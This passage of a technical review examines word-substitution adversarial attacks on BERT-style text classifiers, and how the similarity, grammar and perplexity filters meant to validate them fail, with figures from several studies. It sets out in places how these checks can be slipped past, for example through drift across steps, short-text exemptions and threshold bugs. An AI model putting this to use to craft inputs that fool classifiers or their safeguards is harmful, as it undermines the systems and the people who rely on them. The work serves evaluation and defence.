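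A word can fit the gap without meaning the same as the hidden word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". Masked prediction shares this weakness with ordinary embeddings, since both infer a word's meaning from its context and opposites share contexts. Because the original word is hidden, BERT's predictions for "the food was ___" are also the same whether that word was "good" or "bad". BAE relies on a part-of-speech filter and a sentence encoder to remove unsuitable candidates, but "bad" passes the part-of-speech filter.

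Both BAE and CLARE, the attack from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can also insert a mask between two words and fill it with a new word. CLARE can also merge two neighbouring words by replacing both with a single mask and filling it. An inserted word has no counterpart in the original, so a similarity threshold on word pairs cannot apply to it. BAE changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Adding "lovely" and "pleasant" does little to the meaning, but adding "platform" changes the subject from a film to a film platform.

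In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give BERT the full sentence, without masking the word to be replaced. They argue that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", nothing in the remaining text makes "cat" a more likely prediction than "dog". With the full sentence as input, BERT's predictions for that position should stay closer to "cat", and the attack uses the most probable ones as candidates. This also saves time, because BERT can produce the candidates for every position in one pass.

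Leaving the original word visible does not fully prevent BERT from suggesting antonyms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and they use a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. They do not mention doing so in topic tasks, where an antonym can change the meaning of a text without changing its label.

### How many candidates are synonyms

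Chiang and Lee counted how often replacements from these sources are real synonyms. They began with 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had generated against a BERT classifier on AG News, which contained 26,600 replaced words. They used NLTK, a language-processing library, to determine the sense of each original word automatically, then checked whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym in that sense or in another one. They put other forms of the same word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend", in a separate group.

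Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4 per cent were synonyms in a wrong sense and about 3.8 per cent were other forms of the same word. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the same 26,600 words, with 16.2 per cent in the right sense, 73.2 per cent in a wrong sense and 6.7 per cent in none of the groups. When PWWS attacked three other models, between 70 and 75 per cent of the replacements were wrong-sense synonyms.

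For the other three sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and used each method to generate 30 candidates per word. The table shows the average number of candidates of each type.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
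| Masked prediction | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 amounts to about one right-sense synonym for every four or five words attacked, and 0.08 to one for every twelve or thirteen. Reconstruction did better than masked prediction, as Li and colleagues' argument would lead one to expect, but it also produced slightly more antonyms. (Chiang and Lee attribute masked prediction to BERT-Attack and reconstruction to BAE, the reverse of what the original papers describe. The counts are unaffected, because they ran both methods themselves.)

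The final substitutions were no better than the candidate lists. When TextFooler attacked BERT on AG News, 0.8 per cent of its substitutions were right-sense synonyms, 3.3 per cent were wrong-sense synonyms, 5.0 per cent were other forms of the original word and 90.9 per cent were none of these, compared with 89.4 per cent for BAE.

### Whether a word outside WordNet is a bad replacement

Chiang and Lee conclude that most of these substitutions are invalid. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that NLTK picks the right sense and that a word WordNet does not list as a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning.

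Errors in identifying word senses would affect the result for PWWS much more than the others. If NLTK assigns the wrong sense to a word, a good synonym ends up in the wrong-sense group. Chiang and Lee do not report how often this happens. Counting synonyms of any sense would raise their share of PWWS's replacements from 20.2 to 95.6 per cent. For counter-fitted embeddings, it would raise the average number of synonyms only from 0.22 to 1.23 out of 30, so the low counts in the table do not depend on NLTK.

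A wrong-sense synonym can be an acceptable replacement. "I highly advocate it" is awkward, but a reader would still take it for praise, so the sentence keeps its label and arguably most of its meaning.

The second assumption is more doubtful. WordNet has only three synonyms for "recommend" in both senses Chiang and Lee discuss, so even an ideal method could not fill a list of 30 with them. The averages are low partly because WordNet lists so few synonyms. WordNet is also a harder test for embeddings than it might seem, because Mrkšić and colleagues took their synonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and none from WordNet.

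Chiang and Lee acknowledge as a limitation that they did not have people rate the words outside WordNet. They argue that a replacement should at least be listed in WordNet, since a word that is not even a synonym is less likely to be valid. As evidence, they print candidates for four words of the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Most are plainly unsuitable. For "private", the embeddings give "soldier" and "camera", and masked prediction gives "google" and "baltimore". But the lists from reconstruction also include "independent" for "private", "crew" for "team" and "announces" for "sets", which would all suit the headline although none is a strict synonym.

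They also cite *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), a study with human raters that allows a rough check of their counts. Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether single substitutions preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For each attack, they showed 100 substitutions as bare pairs of words and another 100 with some of the surrounding text.

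| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, with context | Rated above 5, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The ratings for PWWS support Chiang and Lee's diagnosis. Its substitutions were rated about as highly as TextFooler's when the words stood alone but much lower in context, as one would expect if the replacements are synonyms in the wrong sense. The 13 per cent that scored above 5 is also just below the share of right-sense synonyms.

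The WordNet count seems to understate how many of TextFooler's substitutions are acceptable. Raters gave 24 per cent of them a score above 5, but only about 9 per cent of those in Chiang and Lee's data were WordNet synonyms in any sense or other forms of the same word. The two studies used different samples, and the 24 per cent, based on 100 substitutions, has a margin of error of about eight points. The gap still suggests that a fair number of substitutions outside those two categories are acceptable in context. The attack nevertheless performs poorly, since about three quarters of its substitutions scored below "somewhat agree".

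### What a threshold on word similarity removes

A poor list of candidates would do little harm if a similarity threshold removed the bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested whether the cosine similarity of counter-fitted vectors can separate right-sense synonyms from other replacements, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the threshold accepts, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. They state that a perfect test scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

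| Right-sense synonyms against | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Filtering by similarity therefore removes unrelated words well but does poorly with wrong-sense synonyms. The score for "recommend" and "urge" is the same in every sentence, so no threshold can accept "urge" only where it fits. The near-perfect result for antonyms may not hold for opposites that WordNet does not list, because Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, and Mrkšić and colleagues had used WordNet's antonyms to push the vectors apart.

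Hauser and colleagues found that raters were more likely to accept substitutions with higher word similarity. This is compatible with the weak result for wrong-sense synonyms, because the study pooled substitutions from four attacks, and many from BAE and BERT-Attack were barely related to the original word. The study also measured how often the attacks still succeed against BERT when every replacement must have a word similarity of at least 0.5.

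| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with threshold | Yelp, original | Yelp, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Even this lenient threshold removed most of the successes on AG News, so the attacks had relied heavily on words far from the originals in the counter-fitted embeddings. Some of the rejected replacements may have been good, particularly for PWWS, because counter-fitting did not use WordNet's synonyms.

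Raising the threshold further favours other forms of the original word over its synonyms, because these forms tend to be closer to it. This is also why these forms score below 0.5 in Chiang and Lee's test. In a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, including a word threshold of 0.9, other forms of the original word made up 43.2 per cent of the substitutions, compared with 5.0 per cent in the original attack. One altered news item contains the phrase "turmoil in world oil marketed".

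## Sentence similarity thresholds

A test on word vectors ignores the rest of the sentence, so most substitution attacks also use a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), to compare the original text with the altered text.

### How the test works

Sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts. In some training sets, such as STS-B, people have rated the similarity of each pair, and training adjusts the network so that the cosine similarity of the two vectors matches the rating. Other sets pair texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. SimCSE, an encoder that an attack can use in place of USE, is trained in this second way. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which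 the similarity test requires.

TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class*, the library code for this constraint, lets an attack's designer measure similarity by the cosine or by the angle between the vectors. The angular similarity is

1 − θ / π

where θ is the angle in radians. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

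Cosine similarity and angular similarity rank pairs of texts in the same order but give them different scores. For example, a cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 0.5 radians, which gives an angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841. Confusing the measures matters little at a threshold of 0.8, where the equivalent cosine is 0.809, but it matters more at 0.9, where the equivalent cosine is 0.951. They are easy to confuse because TextAttack's general class for sentence encoders uses the cosine by default, while its constraint for USE uses the angular measure.

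### Where the thresholds come from

Hauser and colleagues list the minimum USE cosine for the four attacks they tested. The table adds the equivalent angles and angular similarities.

| Attack | Lowest cosine | Widest angle | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.936 | 20.6° | 0.886 |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 28.6° | 0.841 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.564 |
| PWWS | no test | – | – |

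BERT-Attack accepts sentence pairs whose vectors are almost at right angles, and PWWS does not compare sentences at all. CLARE accepts a cosine of 0.7. A2T requires 0.9 but uses a different encoder, so its threshold cannot be compared with the others. A strict threshold does not guarantee good substitutions. BAE has the strictest threshold in the table, yet Hauser and colleagues' raters gave its substitutions the lowest scores of the four attacks they judged.

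TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878 comes from a coding error, according to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack. Jin and colleagues set a minimum angular similarity of 0.5, but their code calculated similarity as 1 − θ instead of 1 − θ/π. This limited the angle θ to 0.5 radians, which has a cosine of 0.878. With the division by π, the same setting would have allowed any angle up to a right angle, and the test would have rejected very little.

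BAE's similarity threshold differs between its paper, its original code and the TextAttack library. The paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.8, which allows an angle of 36.9 degrees. Garg and Ramakrishnan built their code on TextFooler's and inherited its error, a missing division by π, so a setting of 0.8 allows only 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.98. TextAttack's developers corrected for the missing π and got 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. This is an angular similarity, but TextAttack applies it as a cosine, which widens the limit to 20.6 degrees.

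Li and colleagues used different thresholds for different datasets in BERT-Attack. In a message that TextAttack's developers quote in their code, they explain that they generated all the altered texts before filtering out those with low scores. The cut-off was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They also say that USE "is not a golden metric". TextAttack's developers chose 0.2 for every dataset, reasoning that an attacker could not work out the right value from the training data. Studies that run TextAttack's version on long reviews therefore probably use a looser filter than Li and colleagues did.

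### Windows and short texts

BERT-Attack compares whole texts, while TextFooler and BAE compare only a 15-word window containing the changed word and the seven words on either side. One changed word is a larger share of 15 words than of a 215-word film review, so the window makes the test more sensitive. When Chiang and Lee switched from windows to whole texts, the similarity scores rose considerably.

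The window also has drawbacks. The encoder receives a fragment that may start and stop mid-sentence. The program centres the window on the newest change, so earlier changes more than seven words away do not affect the score. A long review can therefore pass each check even though the attack has replaced words throughout it.

In TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and BAE, any text of fewer than 15 words automatically gets a score of 1 and passes the sentence similarity test. Garg and Ramakrishnan had similarly lowered the threshold to 0.1 for such texts in their own code, which they say accepts almost everything. The test therefore could not stop an attack from replacing "best" with "worst" in the seven-word review "It ranks among willams' best screen work". Sentences in the MR dataset average about 20 words, so the exemption probably covers a fair number of them.

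### How small changes add up

An attack that replaces several words can compare each new version with either the original text or the version from the previous step. If it uses the previous step, each check measures only the latest substitution, and the text can drift away from the original. TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878 allows a turn of up to 28.6 degrees per step, so three steps in the same direction could turn the vector by 86 degrees and lower its cosine with the original to 0.07, even though every step passed the check.

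TextFooler compares each modified sentence with the sentence from the previous step. To measure the effect of this choice, Hauser and colleagues made the attack compare with the original sentence instead, keeping the sentence threshold and the minimum word similarity of 0.5. They also ran it without any sentence similarity test. The table shows the attack's success rates against BERT.

| Sentence test | AG News | Yelp |
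|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.878, against the previous step | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.878, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

In its usual form, the sentence similarity test lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points on AG News and about one on Yelp. Changing only the reference text lowered it by a further 60 and 41 points, respectively. Raising the threshold lowered it by fewer points, but from lower starting rates. With a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and comparison with the original text, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the success rate from 22.5 to 11.6 per cent on AG News and from 42.6 to 25.2 per cent on Yelp.

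The choice of reference text also complicates comparisons between attacks. Garg and Ramakrishnan's code compares with the previous step, but TextAttack's version of BAE compares with the original. Hauser and colleagues used the library's version, in which BAE succeeded on only 14.3 per cent of AG News items. They note that BAE requires a much higher sentence similarity than BERT-Attack. Part of its disadvantage against TextFooler may also come from the reference text, because TextFooler was still allowed to drift when they recorded its 85.0 per cent. (Chiang and Lee list the reference texts of TextFooler and BAE the other way round from the library's code.)

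### Why an opposite barely moves the vector

A simple model shows why the score stays high when a single word reverses the meaning. Suppose that a text's vector is the sum of its n word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An attack replaces one word with another whose vector has a cosine of s with the old one and is at right angles to the rest. The cosine between the two text vectors is then

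(n − 1 + s) / n

The next table shows this calculation for an unrelated word (s = 0) and for an opposite that appears in similar contexts (here s = 0.7).

| Words compared | Unrelated word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.957 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 0.980 |
| 43 (average AG News item) | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| 215 (average IMDB review) | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Among these examples, only replacing a word with an unrelated one in a seven-word text lowers the similarity score below TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. In a 15-word window, the attack could replace six words with their opposites before the score fell below it. Real encoders also respond to word order and combinations of words, so these figures illustrate how longer texts dilute the effect of a changed word but do not predict actual scores.

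Chiang and Lee measured the effect with USE itself. They took AG News items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced words at the positions it had changed, in random order. Each series used one type of replacement: synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in a wrong sense, antonyms, other forms of the same word, random common words or random rare words. They replaced one to ten words and calculated the cosine similarity with the original in a 15-word window around the latest replacement. TextFooler changes about nine of the 39 words in an average item, so ten is a realistic upper limit.

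The average score fell with more word replacements, but it depended little on whether they preserved the meaning. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms in the wrong sense scored as high as those in the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest, although they often make a sentence ungrammatical. Even with random common words as replacements, the average stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. TextFooler's threshold would reject a text with a score of 0.80, but CLARE's and BERT-Attack's would not.

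Scores varied widely around these averages. For any number of replacements, the scores of the different types of substitution overlapped so much that no threshold could separate acceptable ones from bad ones. A higher threshold mainly limits how many words an attack can change. This can reduce the damage to a text, but it is a weak safeguard for tasks in which one word determines the label.

### Other encoders

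A better general-purpose encoder does not seem to solve the problem. Chiang and Lee repeated the test with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, trained on a billion text pairs, and all-mpnet-base-v2, the highest-ranked model in a widely used package of sentence encoders. Neither could filter out bad substitutions, and the results for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 closely resembled those for USE.

Two weaker models, A2T's encoder (a small relative of BERT fine-tuned on STS-B) and a similar model based on RoBERTa, separated antonyms from synonyms somewhat more clearly than USE did on average. A2T's encoder still could not distinguish right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms very well, and its publishers had by then marked it as outdated because of the low quality of its embeddings. Chiang and Lee suggest that training only on STS-B may help models detect bad substitutions. That would make sense if STS-B's human raters gave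 low scores to sentence pairs in which a small change reverses the meaning, but two models are not much evidence. Chiang and Lee recommend trying DiffCSE, an encoder that other researchers have shown to detect small differences between sentences.

### Matching word by word

BERTScore is a variant of the same idea that does not squeeze a text into one vector. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own vector, which depends on the surrounding text. As TextAttack's documentation describes it, the method pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If x₁ to xₙ are the token vectors of one text and y₁, y₂ and so on those of the other, the average similarity of the best matches is

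R = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

A second average, P, is over the tokens of the other text. The usual score combines P with the first average, R, as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

BERTScore compares text word by word, which should make it easier to notice that "sitting" has become "standing". But the score is still an average. If 14 tokens match almost perfectly and the fifteenth has a similarity of 0.7 to its counterpart, the score is 0.98, as in the model above. The word vectors also come from a masked language model, so words with opposite meanings tend to have similar vectors.

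*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) compared USE and BERTScore on three sets of sentence pairs. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, some with the same meaning. PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. For the third set, Morris replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the words in 1,000 SNLI sentences with WordNet synonyms or antonyms. The figures are the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so guessing would give 0.5.

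| Sentence pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI with synonyms or antonyms | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE does well on ordinary questions, which often differ in many words. It is only moderately better than guessing on the two sets that resemble the output of a substitution attack. BERTScore does better on those sets, but it would still rank the antonym version above the synonym version about three times in ten.

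### Attacks on the constraint itself

A similarity model is also a neural network, so attacks can fool it too. SNLI, the source of the third set of pairs, tests whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Morris, the first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the second is "Two men are sitting down". The victim model correctly predicts that the second follows from the first. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly changes its prediction to contradiction. But the altered sentence has a USE cosine of 0.93 with the original, so the attack would pass a threshold of 0.878 and count as a success against the victim model, even though the similarity model made the mistake.

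Morris calls an altered text a first-order adversarial example if it fools the victim model and the similarity model correctly accepts it. A text that fools the similarity model is a second-order example, regardless of the victim model's output.

To measure how vulnerable a similarity model is, Morris ran two attacks at many different thresholds.

1. The first-order attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms until the victim model changes its answer. The altered text must stay above the similarity threshold.
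2. The second-order attack ignores the victim model and replaces words with WordNet antonyms. It succeeds if it can change at least three words while the similarity score stays above the threshold.

In both attacks, Morris used the language model GPT-2 to filter out words that fit the context badly, rejecting any replacement whose log-probability was at least 2.0 below the original word's. If the logarithms are natural, a replacement about one-seventh as likely as the original can still pass. Morris encoded whole texts because USE and BERTScore were both trained on full inputs.

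Each threshold gives one success rate for each attack. Plotting the first-order rates against the second-order rates produces a curve, which rises steeply at first if the similarity model accepts many texts with synonyms before it accepts texts with antonyms. Morris's measure, ACCS, is the area under this curve divided by the product of the highest first-order rate and the highest second-order rate, and its best possible value is 1. For example, an area of 0.105 with highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives an ACCS of 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5.

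Morris ran the attacks on 100 examples each from SNLI, MR and SST-2, which is another set of film-review excerpts. Each dataset had three victim models, all BERT or close variants of it.

| Dataset | ACCS with USE | ACCS with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.678–0.730 | 0.569–0.590 |
| SST-2 | 0.423–0.511 | 0.290–0.407 |
| MR | 0.383–0.466 | 0.382–0.448 |

USE had a higher value than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, though in one the values were 0.383 and 0.382. The paper's abstract calls USE effective and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but its discussion is more cautious and says that neither did especially well.

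The result reverses the ranking from the synonym and antonym pairs, where BERTScore did better. Morris attributes this to BERTScore being better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. The second-order attack has to change three words, which would favour USE. If Morris is right, the comparison is weak evidence of which score would catch the single change from "best" to "worst".

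The minimum of three words is also a problem because the first-order attack can succeed after changing one word. A score that only counted changed words would therefore tend to admit the synonym texts first, and could get a respectable ACCS without measuring meaning. The method also assumes that the synonym texts preserve meaning. There is reason to doubt this, since Chiang and Lee found that about three quarters of PWWS substitutions were WordNet synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

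Morris also found that the first-order attack succeeded more than twice as often as the second-order attack at any threshold, and inferred that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the victim model. But the two rates come from separate attacks with different goals, so they do not show what share of an ordinary attack's successes are second-order examples.

The similarity model's mistakes can account for a large share of an attack's recorded successes even if that model is rarely wrong. Suppose that 100 altered texts pass the similarity test and that the true label has changed for only 10. A good classifier correctly changes its answer on 9 of those 10 and mistakenly changes it on 9 of the other 90. The attack records 18 successes, half of which are the similarity model's mistakes. If a better classifier makes only 1 mistake on the 90, the attack records 10 successes,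 9 of which are the similarity model's mistakes. A successful attack therefore reveals less about the victim model as that model gets stronger, unless the similarity test also improves.

### Average scores as evidence

Many papers also report the average similarity of their adversarial examples as a sign of quality. When the attack already used the same encoder as a filter, the average is high partly because the filter removed low-scoring examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their message about BERT-Attack that filtering lowers the success rate but can raise the USE score.

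Singh and colleagues continue the practice in their 2026 paper. They report an average similarity of 0.91 for A2T on AG News, but text can score that high even when words are replaced with their antonyms. In one of Morris's examples, a film review scored 0.92 after an attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old".

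## Grammar checkers and fluency filters

An altered text can score high on similarity and still be bad English, for example when an attack changes only the ending of a word. Some attacks therefore add a filter for grammar or fluency.

| Filter | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech matching | a word and its replacement, in their sentences | same word class or not | accepts the wrong form of the right class |
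| Rule-based grammar checker | a text | a list of suspected errors | misses errors that no rule covers |
| Language-model perplexity | a text, or the words around a change | a number, lower for more expected wording | penalises rare words |
| Acceptability classifier | a sentence | acceptable or not | may misjudge text unlike its training sentences |

None of these four filters compares the meaning of the altered text with that of the original, so a fluent sentence that states the opposite can pass all of them.

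### Matching parts of speech

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A part-of-speech filter rejects a replacement if its label differs from the original word's. TextFooler, BAE and A2T use such a filter. PWWS does not, which is why it could replace the verb "study" with the noun "bailiwick".

TextFooler's part-of-speech constraint makes a large exception by letting nouns and verbs replace each other, as Chiang and Lee note. In one news item, TextFooler changed "Unions representing workers" to "Syndicates portrayal worker", which puts the noun "portrayal" where the sentence needs a verb form.

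Even without this exception, the filter would accept many errors because its labels are often coarse. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) point out in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* that the widely used universal tags have one label for verbs, while a finer scheme separates past, "-ing" and third-person forms. With universal tags, "can't compares" passes as a replacement for "can't compare". Finer tags would reject it, but they would also reject harmless changes, such as replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films".

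Taggers can also make mistakes, and they may make more when an attack gives them a sentence it has already damaged. Chiang and Lee recommend testing any model on such abnormal sentences before using it as a constraint.

### What LanguageTool catches

LanguageTool is an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words. Morris and colleagues ran it on the output of two attacks and later built it into their stricter version of TextFooler, which rejects any change that adds an error.

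The test has to compare the altered text with the original, because LanguageTool also reports errors in ordinary text. Chiang and Lee looked for AG News items without any reported errors and found 1,039. The test set has about 7,600 items, so if they checked them all, LanguageTool flagged about 86 per cent of the unaltered items. Names, agency abbreviations and the clipped grammar of headlines probably explain many of these reports.

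Morris and colleagues found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's examples and 32 per cent of the genetic attack's. The two figures are not directly comparable because the genetic attack's examples all came from IMDB and had fooled an LSTM, while TextFooler's came from IMDB, Yelp and MR and had fooled BERT. On IMDB alone, TextFooler's figure was 52.8 per cent.

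The share also varied with the dataset. For TextFooler, it was 61.2 per cent on Yelp, 28.3 on MR, 26.7 on SNLI and 20.1 on MNLI. Long reviews have more replaced words, so they are more likely to contain at least one new error. The 38 per cent in the paper's abstract matches the plain average of TextFooler's results on the five datasets. The 39 per cent in its introduction is instead the increase in the number of errors from the original texts to the altered ones.

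Some types of error became more than ten times as common. The next table gives LanguageTool's counts for 3,115 examples from the two attacks.

| Error | Example from an altered text | In originals | In altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| "-ing" form directly after a pronoun | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
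| Wrong verb form after words like "can't" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun after "it" | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after a pronoun and "can" | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

Errors of these types rose from 67 in the original texts to 1,054 in the altered ones. Most involve a wrong word ending or a word of the wrong class, which a strict part-of-speech filter with fine-grained labels could have caught. People seldom make these errors, as the low counts for the originals show, so the errors may reveal that a program altered the text.

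A dataset's format can interfere with a grammar checker's rules. The sentences in MR are in lower case and already tokenized, with spaces around the punctuation, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some of them. A rule that relies on capital letters to recognise names, or on normal spacing to find the end of a clause, may raise a false alarm or miss a real error. Comparison with the original cancels false alarms that occur in both versions, but it cannot recover missed errors. TextFooler's low figure on MR may therefore partly reflect the format, as well as the short sentences.

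### The verb forms LanguageTool misses

Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter version of TextFooler often produced wrong verb forms even though LanguageTool had checked every change. To measure how many such errors LanguageTool misses, they took the 1,039 AG News items without reported errors and changed their verbs by fixed rules. Third-person present verbs became base forms, past-tense verbs became "-ing" forms, and all other verbs became third-person present forms.

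The rules changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item, so it caught at most about 22 per cent of the changes. It reported nothing in an item that began "IBM to hires even more new workers", although a wrong form after "to" is one of the errors in the table above. Its rules evidently miss some instances of the patterns they are meant to catch.

The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because not every changed verb is clearly an error. One item changed "misses" to "miss" in "company misses analysts' expectations", which is acceptable in British English, where a company can take a plural verb. "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" could be a caption. But such cases would have to be very common to account for most of the 78 per cent.

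An attack exploits these gaps because it keeps trying replacements until one passes. Morris and colleagues report that none of the texts from their stricter attack contains a new grammatical error, but this result was guaranteed because they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to measure the errors. One of those texts changes the headline "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Vote" to "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted". LanguageTool misses some of the ungrammatical word forms that strict similarity thresholds favour, and removing the LanguageTool check barely raised the attack's success rate.

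### How perplexity scores a sentence

A language model can score any wording without hand-written rules. It assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If a text has n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that assigned each of 100 words a probability of 1/100 at every step would have a perplexity of 100. Real models score tokens, including punctuation, but this example uses whole words for simplicity.

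TextFooler changed the film review "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". The table compares these two texts with two made-up alternatives, using invented probabilities for all four. In each text, "A" has probability 0.1 and "flick" has probability 0.01.

| Text | Second word | Third word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grating, emaciated flick | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 316 |
| A grates, lanky flick | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 562 |
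| A grating, etiolated flick | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 562 |
| A charming, clever flick | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56 |

The product of the four probabilities for the original is 10⁻¹⁰, whose natural logarithm is −23.03. Dividing by −4 gives 5.76, and exp(5.76) is about 316.

In the second text, "grates" is 100 times less probable than "grating", but "lanky" is ten times more probable than "emaciated", which offsets half the penalty on the logarithmic scale. The third text is correct English and close in meaning to the original, since "etiolated" means pale and feeble. It gets the same score as the ungrammatical second text because "etiolated" is rare, so no perplexity threshold can accept one and reject the other. The fourth text turns the insult into praise and has the lowest perplexity because its words are common and fit together well.

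Perplexity is an average, so a single error also matters less in a longer text. If a wrong word is 100 times less probable than the word it replaces and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/n), where n is the number of words. That factor is 3.2 for a four-word text, 1.26 for a 20-word sentence and only 1.02 for a 215-word film review, so the error would barely affect whether the whole review passes a perplexity limit.

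### Perplexity as a ranking, a limit or a penalty

Alzantot and colleagues avoid this dilution by comparing candidates for the same position. Their genetic attack finds up to eight neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embeddings, puts each into the sentence and keeps the four that a language model scores highest. The filter ranks candidates without setting a minimum score, so it can keep four bad ones or discard four good ones.

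One of their printed examples replaces "considered" with "regarded" in "the one part I considered slightly funny". "Regarded" needs "as" after it, but the word must have been among the four best-scoring candidates.

Other attacks set a minimum score, as Morris did with GPT-2 when testing similarity models. SSCAE, an attack from 2024, sets thresholds on scores from both USE and GPT-2, according to *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025).

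A third method makes fluency part of the quantity that the attack minimises. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, represent the altered text as a table of probabilities for every possible token at every position. Their attack uses gradients to adjust the table so as to reduce

L = ℓ + λ₁ · NLL + λ₂ · (1 − R)

Here ℓ measures how far the victim model is from making a mistake, NLL is the negative log-likelihood (−Σ ln pᵢ, the sum from the perplexity formula), and R is a BERTScore for similarity to the original. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count.

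This kind of penalty has no cut-off, so a large enough gain in fooling the model can outweigh a loss of fluency. The trade is limited because ℓ falls to zero once a wrong label leads the right one by a chosen margin. After that, the attack can reduce L only by making the text more fluent or more similar to the original. Finally, the attack draws texts from the table until the victim model misclassifies one. Guo and colleagues do not test these texts further for fluency or meaning.

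The attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent, with an average USE similarity of 0.82. Inserting "not" can leave a sentence just as fluent, so only the BERTScore term could penalize it. But Morris found that BERTScore distinguishes poorly between synonyms and antonyms.

*TextGrad* (2022) uses a masked language model for a similar penalty, but counts only the increase in the model's loss after a replacement. Rare words already in the original therefore do not count against the altered text, but a rare synonym still would.

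Low perplexity does not guarantee readable text if the attack has optimised for it. In a study of attacks on chat models, *FLRT* (2024) reports that texts optimised for low perplexity could look nonsensical to people.

### Classifiers of acceptability and suspicion

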